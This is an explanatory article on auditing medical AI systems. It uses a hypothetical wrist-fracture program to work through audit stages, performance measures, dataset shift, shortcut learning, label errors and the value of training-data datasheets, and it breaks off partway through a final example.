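# Training, Test and Deployment Data in the Audit of Medical AI Systems

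## What a medical algorithmic audit is and which datasets it uses

A medical algorithmic audit is a structured search for the errors of a medical AI system, their causes and their consequences. Most of these systems are programs that have learned from past cases to detect, grade or predict a disease. An auditor looks for the conditions under which such a program makes errors, such as a kind of patient, a make of scanner or a practice specific to one hospital, whereas developers usually report how often it is right. The evidence comes from several different datasets that accumulate over the system's life.

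Suppose a company is developing a program that looks for broken wrists on X-rays. Three hospitals supply 200,000 old images with the radiologists' reports, which the company uses to label each image "fracture" or "no fracture". The company uses 180,000 of the images to adjust the program's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an image into a score between 0 and 1, until the scores fit the labels. It holds back the other 20,000 to compare versions of the program, pick the best, and choose the score above which the program flags an image. A fourth hospital, which had no part in the development, then tests the finished program on 1,000 of its own X-rays, using labels that two specialists have agreed on. The results are good, and a fifth hospital buys the program and uses it on every wrist X-ray from the emergency department. This hospital's computers store the image, the score, the doctor's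 decision and, for some patients, the result of a later scan or operation that settles whether the wrist was broken.

The 180,000 images are training data and the 20,000 are internal validation data. The fourth hospital's 1,000 cases are previous test data, and the records accumulating at the fifth hospital are deployment data. An auditor at the fifth hospital would like to see all four datasets, but the hospital holds only the deployment data.

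### The audit framework

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing medical AI systems. It takes its basic structure from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which was written mostly by Google employees for technology companies in general. In that earlier procedure, a company's own employees examine a product before launch and check it against the company's declared ethical principles. The 2020 paper illustrates this with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse.

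Raji and colleagues preferred internal auditors because employees can examine everything, including the training data and intermediate models. Companies protect these as trade secrets, so an outside auditor can often do no more than send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. Raji and colleagues concede that an internal auditor has the drawback of sharing an interest with the organisation under audit.

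Their five stages carry over into the medical version, with the content changed:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the program is for (its intended use) and what good it should do (its intended impact). For the wrist program the use might be adults in an emergency department, and the impact fewer patients who go home with a missed break. They also name any outcome so severe that it must never happen.
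2. Mapping. They trace the program's place in care, from the radiographer who takes the image to the doctor who acts on the flag, and ask at each step what could go wrong. The method is failure modes and effects analysis, an old tool of safety engineers in aerospace and elsewhere. Each risk gets a score for severity, for frequency and, where it helps, for how readily staff would notice the failure. The combined score ranks the risks against each other; Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety.
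3. Artifact collection. The artifacts are the documents and materials that the audit needs: the statements from the earlier stages, the datasets and descriptions of them, the results of earlier evaluations, and the model itself or at least a way to run it on new cases.
4. Testing. The auditors go through the errors one by one in search of common features, measure performance separately in subgroups of cases, and feed the program inputs that they expect to be difficult.
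5. Reflection. They weigh the findings against the intended use, decide what to do about them, write a report and plan the next audit.

Liu and colleagues divide the work between the developer and the user, in practice the hospital and its clinicians. Both can search for errors and test subgroups. The developer knows the training data and can change the program by retraining it, adjusting the score at which it raises a flag or narrowing its intended use. The hospital can do little to change the program, but it knows the care around it and can add a human check, keep certain patients away from the program or switch it off. It may also agree in advance on a minimum level of performance below which it will stop using the program immediately.

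This division changes who does the audit. Raji and colleagues wrote for an auditor inside the company with full access to its files, whereas Liu and colleagues expect that people who had no part in designing the program will do many medical audits. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by access: a company's own teams see the model's internals, trusted third parties see some of the documentation, and outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. A hospital is hard to place on this scale. It can't see the model's internals, but it holds patient records that the developer may never see, and these show what happened after the program flagged a case. The choice of datasets for a medical audit therefore depends partly on what each dataset could reveal and partly on who can get access to it.

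Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021) define the audit more broadly, as a detailed assessment at one or more steps of a system's life, from planning to monitored use. Their paper in *Machine Learning for Health* reports on work for the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization. They want an independent body, perhaps one appointed by a government, to carry out the audit, and they add legal requirements to the technical and clinical questions. They also hold that an auditor needs a solid understanding of the training data and of independent test data. Xiaoxuan Liu, first author of the 2022 framework, is among the signatories.

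### Errors, failure modes and the measures of performance

Liu and colleagues define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, or a correct output that the program reached by a plainly flawed route. For example, surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and a program may learn to recognise the ink instead of the cancer. It will then be right about many marked moles but unreliable on unmarked ones. A failure mode is a tendency to fail repeatedly under particular conditions. The wrist program makes an error when it misses one fracture, and it has a failure mode if it tends to miss fractures whenever a plaster cast covers the wrist. The hospital can respond to that failure mode, for example by sending every wrist in plaster to a radiologist.

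To see how a failure mode can stay out of sight, one needs the usual measures of performance. Suppose the fourth hospital's test on 1,000 X-rays came out as follows:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fracture | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right, here 810 of 1,000, or 81%. Accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flagged anyone would score 90% on these patients while missing every fracture.

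Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the operating point, the score above which the program flags a case. Lowering it makes the program catch more fractures but also raise more false alarms. The same model can therefore have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and a hospital may want a different pair from the one the developer suggested.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), does not depend on the operating point. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if three fractures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy wrists score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one fracture and one healthy wrist. The fracture scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives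 1.

The AUC depends on the order of the scores but not on their size. If a software fault halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but the sensitivity at a fixed operating point could fall sharply. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, does depend on the size of the scores. In a well-calibrated program, about 30 of every 100 wrists with a score of 0.3 are broken.

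All of these are averages over the cases tested. Suppose that 10 of the 100 fractures in the test were in plaster casts, and that the program caught 4 of those and 86 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is then 40% for wrists in plaster and 96% for the rest, but still 90% overall. An auditor could not see this difference in the table of counts. Ten cases are too few to prove a failure mode, but they are enough to justify looking further.

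Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients with a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 among patients without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model performed worse on the patients for whom a warning would matter. When an overall result masks poorer performance in a subgroup, the problem is called hidden stratification. An audit of a hip fracture detector found another example, with an error rate of 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints, against 2.5% overall.

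Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, as when a reader searches only part of the image or stops after finding one abnormality. Programs do not fail in those ways, so a program can match a radiologist's average performance and still miss different patients, with different consequences.

### Dataset shift

An average from one hospital may also fail to hold in the next. Dataset shift is a difference between the data that a system was built on and the data that it now meets. Liu and colleagues name five kinds, all of which the wrist program could run into at the fifth hospital:

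- Population shift: the patients are older, or differ in some other characteristic, from those at the three hospitals that supplied the training images.
- Prevalence shift: fractures are more common or rarer.
- Acquisition shift: the X-ray machine or its settings differ.
- Manifestation shift: the condition itself looks different, for instance because patients arrive with hairline cracks where the earlier hospitals saw displaced bones.
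- Annotation shift: the doctors who supply the answers follow another rule, and count an old healed break as a fracture.

Prevalence shift can make a program perform worse in practice even if its sensitivity and specificity don't change. In the test above, 90 of 270 flags were correct, or one in three. At a clinic where only 20 of every 1,000 wrists are broken, the same program would flag 18 of the 20 fractures and 196 of the 980 healthy wrists. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct, and the staff may well stop paying attention to them.

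Acquisition shift can be large even when people can barely see it. Liu and colleagues plotted brain scans from four sites and found that, before any correction, the site was the largest source of variation. Standard image processing reduced the difference. A program can generally be expected to do well on cases that resemble its training data and to become less predictable as cases differ more from that data, but with medical images it is often hard to tell which cases differ greatly.

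Sources use different terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), uses "data drift" and notes that users may not notice when the systems that supply a device's input change over time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai et al., 2025) uses "distributional shift" for the wrong predictions that result from a data mismatch. The mismatch and the errors are better kept separate, because a program may still work well on images from a new X-ray machine.

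### Four datasets

The four datasets from the story of the wrist program have the following definitions.

- Training data are the cases from which the model learned its parameters.
- Internal validation data are cases from the same source as the training data, which the developer holds back to tune and check the model during development.
- Previous test data are cases with known answers on which someone evaluated the finished system before the present audit.
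- Deployment data are the inputs, outputs, logs and later outcomes that arise as a by-product of using the system.

A "known answer", or ground truth, is the answer that the evaluators treat as correct, such as a surgical finding or an expert panel's reading. Deployment data often lack ground truth and have only weak labels, which are indirect and fallible signs of whether an output was right, such as a clinician's decision to override the program or an incident report.

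A case's category depends on how people use it. If the company retrains the program on X-rays from the fifth hospital, those deployment data become training data for the next version. An auditor can also collect new cases with known answers for the audit, and these will count as previous test data in the next audit.

Liu and colleagues name three datasets where this list has four, because they treat internal validation data as a possible part of the training data. This is reasonable, since both come from the same hospitals and sit on the same company's servers, but the difference between them matters for an audit. The company fitted the program's parameters to the 180,000 training images, so the program may get nearly all of them right however it performs elsewhere. The company did not fit the parameters to the other 20,000 images, so the program's mistakes on them give some indication of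 how it would perform on new cases from the same hospitals. But the company used those 20,000 to choose the winning version and the operating point, so they cannot count as an independent test either.

European law makes the same distinction. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, defines training data as data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters". Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its other settings and its learning process, and they may be a separate dataset or part of the training set. Testing data provide an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service. This definition is narrower than previous test data. If the fifth hospital ran its own test a year after the purchase, it would not cover those cases. Input data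 are what the system receives and bases its output on, so the term covers the X-ray but not the score, the doctor's response or the operation three weeks later. Article 3 has no term for data of these later kinds. It defines only the activity of post-market monitoring, in which the provider (roughly the developer) collects and reviews experience from use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, reworded one definition in Article 3 and added two, none of them about data.

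"Validation" has almost opposite meanings in machine learning and medical device law. In machine learning, it means tuning and checking a model during development, and the AI Act follows that usage. For medical devices, the FDA guidance uses a definition from US device regulations, "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. "The company validated the program on 20,000 X-rays" may therefore mean that the company adjusted the program to suit those X-rays, or that it used them to show that the finished program works. The FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning in their applications. It calls those activities "development" and reserves "test data" for the evidence on the finished product. Liu and colleagues use both senses in a single sentence, which places "internal validation"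 under training data and gives "validation of the algorithm" as a purpose of test data.

For an auditor the practical differences between the four come down to possession, answers, independence and freshness:

| Dataset | Who usually holds it | Are the answers known? | Has the model seen the cases? | Does it reflect current patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Yes, with some wrong labels | Yes, it fitted its parameters to them | No, only past patients at the source hospitals |
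| Internal validation data | Developer | Yes, with some wrong labels | Not directly, but the developer tuned the model on them | No, same patients and period as the training data |
| Previous test data | Whoever ran the test: developer, hospital or researchers | Yes | No, unless information about them leaked into development | Only if the test was recent and local |
| Deployment data | Hospital, and sometimes the developer | Rarely at the time, for some patients later | No, unless the developer retrains on them | Yes |

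Liu and colleagues argue that access to the complete training data is a low priority because errors on that data often have little to do with errors in use. Wherever possible, however, developers should provide a datasheet that describes how they collected, composed, processed and labelled the data. Liu and colleagues consider both previous test data and deployment data suitable for an audit, though the two may supply different information. Where ground truth is missing from live use, auditors should look for weak labels and clearly state their limits.

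## What the make-up of the training data says about likely failures

Liu and colleagues consider datasheets extremely valuable to an audit because the composition of the training data, such as the under-representation of a group of patients, can suggest likely failure modes. This matters to the fifth hospital because the company is unlikely to hand over 180,000 X-rays but may well agree to describe them.

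Researchers have shown how four properties of training data lead to errors. Some groups of patients may be missing or rare, the disease may be correlated with a particular hospital, scanner or treatment, labels may be wrong, and the label may measure something other than the condition of interest. The researchers could vary the data or check them against better evidence, but an auditor working from a datasheet has only a description of one fixed dataset.

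### Missing or rare patient groups

Training reduces the total error across all training cases. If only 1% of the wrist X-rays are of children, a program can read those badly and still have a low total error. Children's bones also look different from adults' because they have growth plates, bands of cartilage that show up as dark lines, and a program trained on few examples may mistake these for fractures.

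Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues measured how the rarity of men or women in training data affects a model's results for each sex in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with labels for 14 diseases. They built training sets of equal size in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Both sexes contributed the same number of images of each disease, so a difference in illness could not explain a difference in results. They tested the models on men and women separately and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

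The models performed worse on the sex that was missing from their training data. With a 25/75 mix, the average AUC for the minority sex was still significantly lower than after balanced training. Models trained on a 50/50 mix performed about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, so half of a group's images could be replaced with images of the other sex without a measurable loss. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert, a second public collection with 224,316 images.

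### Correlations with the hospital, the scanner or the treatment

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no reliable link to the disease. Training does not distinguish such a pattern from a genuine sign of disease, because using either one reduces the training error.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is based on 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling there was also more liberal, and included cases where the radiologist had mentioned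 pneumonia only as a possibility.

A model trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each source alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The pooled AUC can exceed both because recognising the hospital helps when the test mixes images from the two sources. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, there is about a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A program that scored every image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate would rank all of those pairs correctly. Pairs from the same hospital would be ties, which count half, so the program's AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and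 colleagues tried this rule on their test images and measured 0.861.

To use this shortcut, a network must be able to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained one that did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but the network did not depend on them. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average.

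To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, they then assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. Each group had half its patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from these two sources | AUC in Indiana |
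|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the diagnosis correlated with the hospital, the better the model did at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

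A datasheet that listed the pneumonia rate for each hospital would have been enough to raise the suspicion. Other shortcuts are harder to find from a datasheet. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, classifying all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues understood how the network told the departments apart only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white reversed.

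Similar problems occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were accurate on images from their training sources but poor on images from elsewhere. They suspect the cause is differences in the X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. Three FDA statisticians, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), recommend common-sense checks of the training data for such cases in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. Their example is a dataset in which all the diseased patients were imaged on one instrument, and a label on the image identifies that instrument.

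Correlations with treatment are harder to detect, because testing at another hospital may not expose them. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and most hospitals use portable X-ray machines for sicker patients. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits such habits may generalise well and still have little clinical use. If a description of the training data shows that many of the X-rays were taken after treatment had begun, the auditor has a reason to look at untreated patients separately.

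A model can get worse at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, cites a systematic review in which the AUC of radiological diagnosis models commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 on external data. Vallée attributes such losses to shortcuts, differences in prevalence and patient mix, and labels that vary between institutions, and notes that the three can occur together.

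### Wrong labels

The wrist company took its labels from radiologists' reports. The labels in the large public chest X-ray datasets also come from reports, which software searches for mentions of disease. A label can be wrong because the radiologist missed something or because the software misread the report.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked the labels in ChestX-ray14 and MURA, a collection of 40,561 upper-limb X-rays, by looking at the images. In ChestX-ray14, the labels' positive predictive value (the share of images labelled with a disease that show it) was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated. If 90 of 100 labels for a disease were right according to the documentation, inspection would have confirmed between 60 and 80. An auditor who relied on the documentation would have overestimated the labels' accuracy.

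Larrazabal and colleagues used these labels, and so did Zech and colleagues for their NIH images. The AUCs in both studies therefore measure agreement with labels that are often wrong. If the label errors were spread evenly, they affect the absolute AUCs more than the comparisons between training sets.

What a program learns from label errors also depends on how the errors are spread. If 5% of the wrist labels are wrong at random, the great majority of visible breaks are still labelled "fracture", and with enough images the program can learn the right pattern. But suppose an inexperienced doctor at one of the three hospitals reads the children's X-rays and overlooks hairline cracks. Hairline cracks in children are then often labelled "no fracture", and the program learns to repeat the doctor's mistake. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), which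 studies the problem in mammography, gives a similar example in which a less experienced radiologist works at a centre that mainly serves one population, so that population's labels contain more errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether chest X-ray labels are wrong more often for some patient groups than for others. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist checked the output of CheXpert's labelling software against the original reports. The software's "No Finding" labels were right only 64.1% of the time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, but it was lower for patients aged 80 and over, and the classifiers also performed poorly on this group. Wrong labels may explain the classifiers' poor performance, but old patients often have several diseases at once, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to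 classify. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) looked at disagreement between radiologists instead and found no subgroup with a disproportionate share of it.

Label errors also make failures harder to measure, because test cases from the same source carry the same errors. If the children's hairline cracks are labelled "no fracture" in the test data too, the program's failure to detect them is scored as correct. Errors in test labels can also produce a measured performance gap between groups when the program treats both alike. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) raised this objection to a well-known study of chest X-ray models, and argued that such data cannot be used to separate the algorithm's bias from the dataset's. An auditor can use a datasheet to find out where the labels came from, but someone has to re-read a sample to find out how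 often they are wrong, and for which patients.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

A program can also go wrong when its labels are accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors consider those above the 55th. The program is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label it learned to predict was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The program did not use race as an input.

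The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The discrepancy arises because Black patients have on average $1,801 less spent on them a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicts costs accurately underestimates Black patients' needs. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to research on mistrust and on how doctors perceive Black patients.

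The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the automatic threshold, come from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, but none reached 46.5%. Changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% with total cost to 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. With avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) as the label, the share was 21.0%.

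The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped, because their records would have shown the same low costs. A test against the program's own label would not have revealed the problem either, since the program predicted costs well. A single line in a datasheet stating that the label is total cost is enough to make an auditor suspicious. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that outsiders without a program's training data, objective and method can only guess at the mechanism. But they trained their comparison models on the hospital's data instead of the manufacturer's national training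 set. Their case rested on knowing the label and having the patients' later health records.

### From composition to failure

For under-represented groups, the example that Liu and colleagues give, the reasoning from a datasheet to a failure runs as follows:

1. A group of patients is rare in the training data.
2. Models learn rare groups less well.
3. So the system will fail on this group.

Each step is open to doubt, starting with what counts as a rare group. An auditor can see only the groups that the developer recorded, usually by sex, age and ethnicity. *From Detection to Mitigation*, for example, gives the racial composition of CheXpert as 78.2% White, 14.7% Asian and 7.1% Black. But a model may fail on groups that the developer did not record. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to search for groups of similar images on which a model did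 badly. On CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with more detailed records, it consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. A comparison by recorded characteristics showed no group that weak. Among images of skin lesions, the search found a group of 738 on which the model was right only 5% of the time. The images within each group had similar visual features, and the groups did not correspond to patient demographics.

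*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports the same contrast for a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model was trained on 178,684 images from CheXpertPlus and reached an AUC of 0.85, and its performance differed only slightly between subgroups defined by the recorded characteristics. A datasheet that shows a well-balanced dataset therefore offers little reassurance.

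A group that makes up only 3% of the wrist company's training data still supplies 5,400 images, which may be enough if its fractures look like everyone else's.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined that last condition in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, the most direct test of whether models learn rare groups less well. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and continued training them on 11 sets of equal size, in which a chosen group's share of the cases ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The medical tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, a public chest X-ray dataset, and classifying skin lesions in HAM10000, a public set of skin images.

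The results varied widely between groups. On MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for old patients was the same whether the continued training included only old patients or none. On HAM10000, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the continued training included none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the initial training data nor the model's initial poor performance on it explained the differences. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the initial chest X-ray training data, but adding more of them did not reduce the model's error on them.

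Alloula and colleagues propose that what matters is how differently the model represents the groups internally. Before it gives a score, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. Take all diseased patients, or all healthy ones, and compare the representations of two groups within them. The total variation distance measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose this distance is at most ε for both the diseased and the healthy. If one then trains only the last layer of the network, once on each of two datasets with different shares of the groups, the following holds for every group:

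difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

For example, if ε is 0.02 and the two versions differ by 0.01 in overall accuracy, no group's accuracy can differ by more than 0.05. When the distance is large, the differences can be large but need not be. In the experiments, however, a group's accuracy depended more on its share of the training data when the model separated that group more clearly. These groups were more often defined by a feature of the image, such as the X-ray view or the source of a skin photograph, than by a feature of the patient.

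The same pattern held for two radiology foundation models, which are large models that were trained on over a million images and that developers adapt to particular tasks. Balancing the adaptation data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by X-ray view or type of procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by two to three percentage points. A datasheet that recorded sex and race but not view would therefore leave out the more useful information.

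This seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that the share of women clearly mattered. The likely explanation is a difference in the models' earlier training. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs, so a model with 0% women in its training set had never processed a woman's chest X-ray. The models of Alloula and colleagues had already learned from both sexes, and the main experiments changed only their last layer. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks, a group's share had up to ten times as much influence on the model's error. An auditor should therefore ask which stage of training a datasheet describes. If the wrist company adapted a foundation model, a datasheet on its own 180,000 images describes only part of the model's training data.

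A model may do worse on a rare group for reasons other than the group's rarity. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested models on three public datasets in which patients under 40 made up 19.1%, 31.8% and 6.3% of the cases. This age group had the worst results in all three, with F1 scores of 0.436, 0.622 and 0.339, and the paper attributes this to under-representation. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, so it falls when the disease is rarer. For the wrist program, it would be 0.49 where 10% of wrists are broken and 0.15 where 2% are. The younger patients were probably healthier, and if so, part of their low score is not due to training. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) deals with this problem by resampling the test cases to give every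 group the same prevalence before comparing AUCs.

The same 2025 paper found better results for men than for women in all three datasets. Something other than rarity probably explains the gap, since women account for 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14, close to the even split at which Larrazabal and colleagues found no disadvantage. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) notes that balancing the groups does not remove all the differences in performance between them, and it found further evidence of widespread label errors in the chest X-ray datasets. Results can also be better for women, as the title of a study of brain scans reports: *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*. An auditor might expect the opposite because medical research long relied mainly on male patients.

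An auditor can therefore use the composition of the training data to form hypotheses about likely failures, but can confirm them only with enough cases that have reliable answers. In the wrist example, the program caught 4 of 10 fractures in plaster casts, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 12% to 74%. If it had caught 40 of 100, the range would be about 30% to 50%, and the hospital could be confident of a serious weakness.

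Hypotheses are still useful, because an auditor who searches without them will find failures that do not exist. Among 20 subgroups with no real differences, one will on average look significantly different at the usual 5% level. For this reason, Liu and colleagues want auditors to confirm any subgroup finding in a sufficiently large sample. A datasheet can shorten the list of subgroups to test and show which cases to collect. If only 1% of the wrist company's images came from children, the hospital can gather children's X-rays with known answers. If one of the three source hospitals had far more fractures than the others, the company can report the AUC for each hospital separately. If the labels came from routine reports, two specialists can re-read a few hundred images, including enough from children to show whether the children's labels are worse.

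## Whether an auditor needs the training data or only a description of them

An auditor who has read the wrist company's datasheet will still have questions, such as how many of the children's labels are wrong. The company could answer them by going back to its 180,000 images, or it could let the auditor look at the images. Liu and colleagues think an audit can usually do without the images. Their argument runs as follows:

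1. Deep networks can make almost no errors on their training cases and still perform poorly elsewhere.
2. Errors on the training cases therefore have little to do with errors in use.
3. Training datasets are very large and commercially valuable, so hospitals and outside auditors have trouble getting them.
4. A datasheet and a data flow diagram explain how the data came about, which is as important to know as the data themselves.
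5. Access to the complete training data is therefore a low priority.

Patient privacy is another obstacle, although Liu and colleagues do not mention it at this point. The three source hospitals may have allowed the company to use their X-rays but not to pass them on.

### Errors on the training cases

The best-known evidence for the first step is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017). They randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. Standard image networks still memorised the training set, giving every photograph its random label without error. On new photographs they did no better than chance, because the random labels had no relation to the images.

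If someone had shuffled the wrist company's labels before training, the program might likewise have learned to match the shuffled labels on nearly all 180,000 images. An auditor therefore can't use a high score on the training data to tell a good program from a useless one, or to find wrong labels, since the program is scored against those same labels.

The first two steps are sound, but they concern only the program's errors on the training cases. An auditor may also want to see those cases to look for possible shortcuts, such as the differences between sites in Liu and colleagues' plot of brain scans. Drawing such a plot requires the scans, even though it doesn't require knowing the program's errors. Whether an audit needs the data therefore depends mostly on how much the documents can replace.

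### What the two documents contain

A datasheet describes a dataset, while a data flow diagram follows a case from acquisition until it enters the program. The diagram includes every processing step, the rules for excluding poor-quality images, and a way to trace those excluded.

The diagram can reveal failures that a description of the final dataset would miss. Suppose the wrist company's software discarded 6,000 images as unreadable before training, and most of them showed wrists in plaster. The datasheet for the remaining 180,000 images might not mention plaster. The exclusion rule in the diagram gives an auditor a likely explanation for the program's low sensitivity on wrists in plaster. The auditor can also check whether the fifth hospital applies the same rule. If the hospital sends every X-ray to the program, the program will receive the kind of image that the company removed from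 the training data.

Liu and colleagues' worked example, an audit of the hip fracture detector, suggests that an audit can succeed without the training images. The auditor obtained the validation and test datasets, the model, the design documents and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Liu and colleagues do not list training images among these materials, and the auditor still found the high error rate in patients with abnormal bones or joints. But a single audit cannot show what the training images would have added, and few hospitals could get this much material from a company.

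Documents like these are only useful if their writers include the right things. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024 by a group including Xiaoxuan Liu, were written to define what those are for health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Some of the 29 recommendations are for people who compile datasets, who should document the composition and limitations of the data. The others are for people who use the datasets to build or test AI systems, who should look for biases that could make health inequalities worse. The recommendations are based on the premise that every dataset has limitations, so a datasheet that lists none is a warning sign.

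### Two auditors and an unrecorded habit

Even a careful writer can document only what somebody noticed. Suppose that radiographers at one of the three source hospitals tape a small metal bead to the skin over the most painful spot, but only when the doctor strongly suspects a break. Nobody has written this down. The bead appears as a white dot on 12,000 of the 180,000 images. Of these, 70% have the label "fracture", compared with 20% of the others. The program therefore learns to raise its score when it finds a dot, but the fifth hospital does not use beads.

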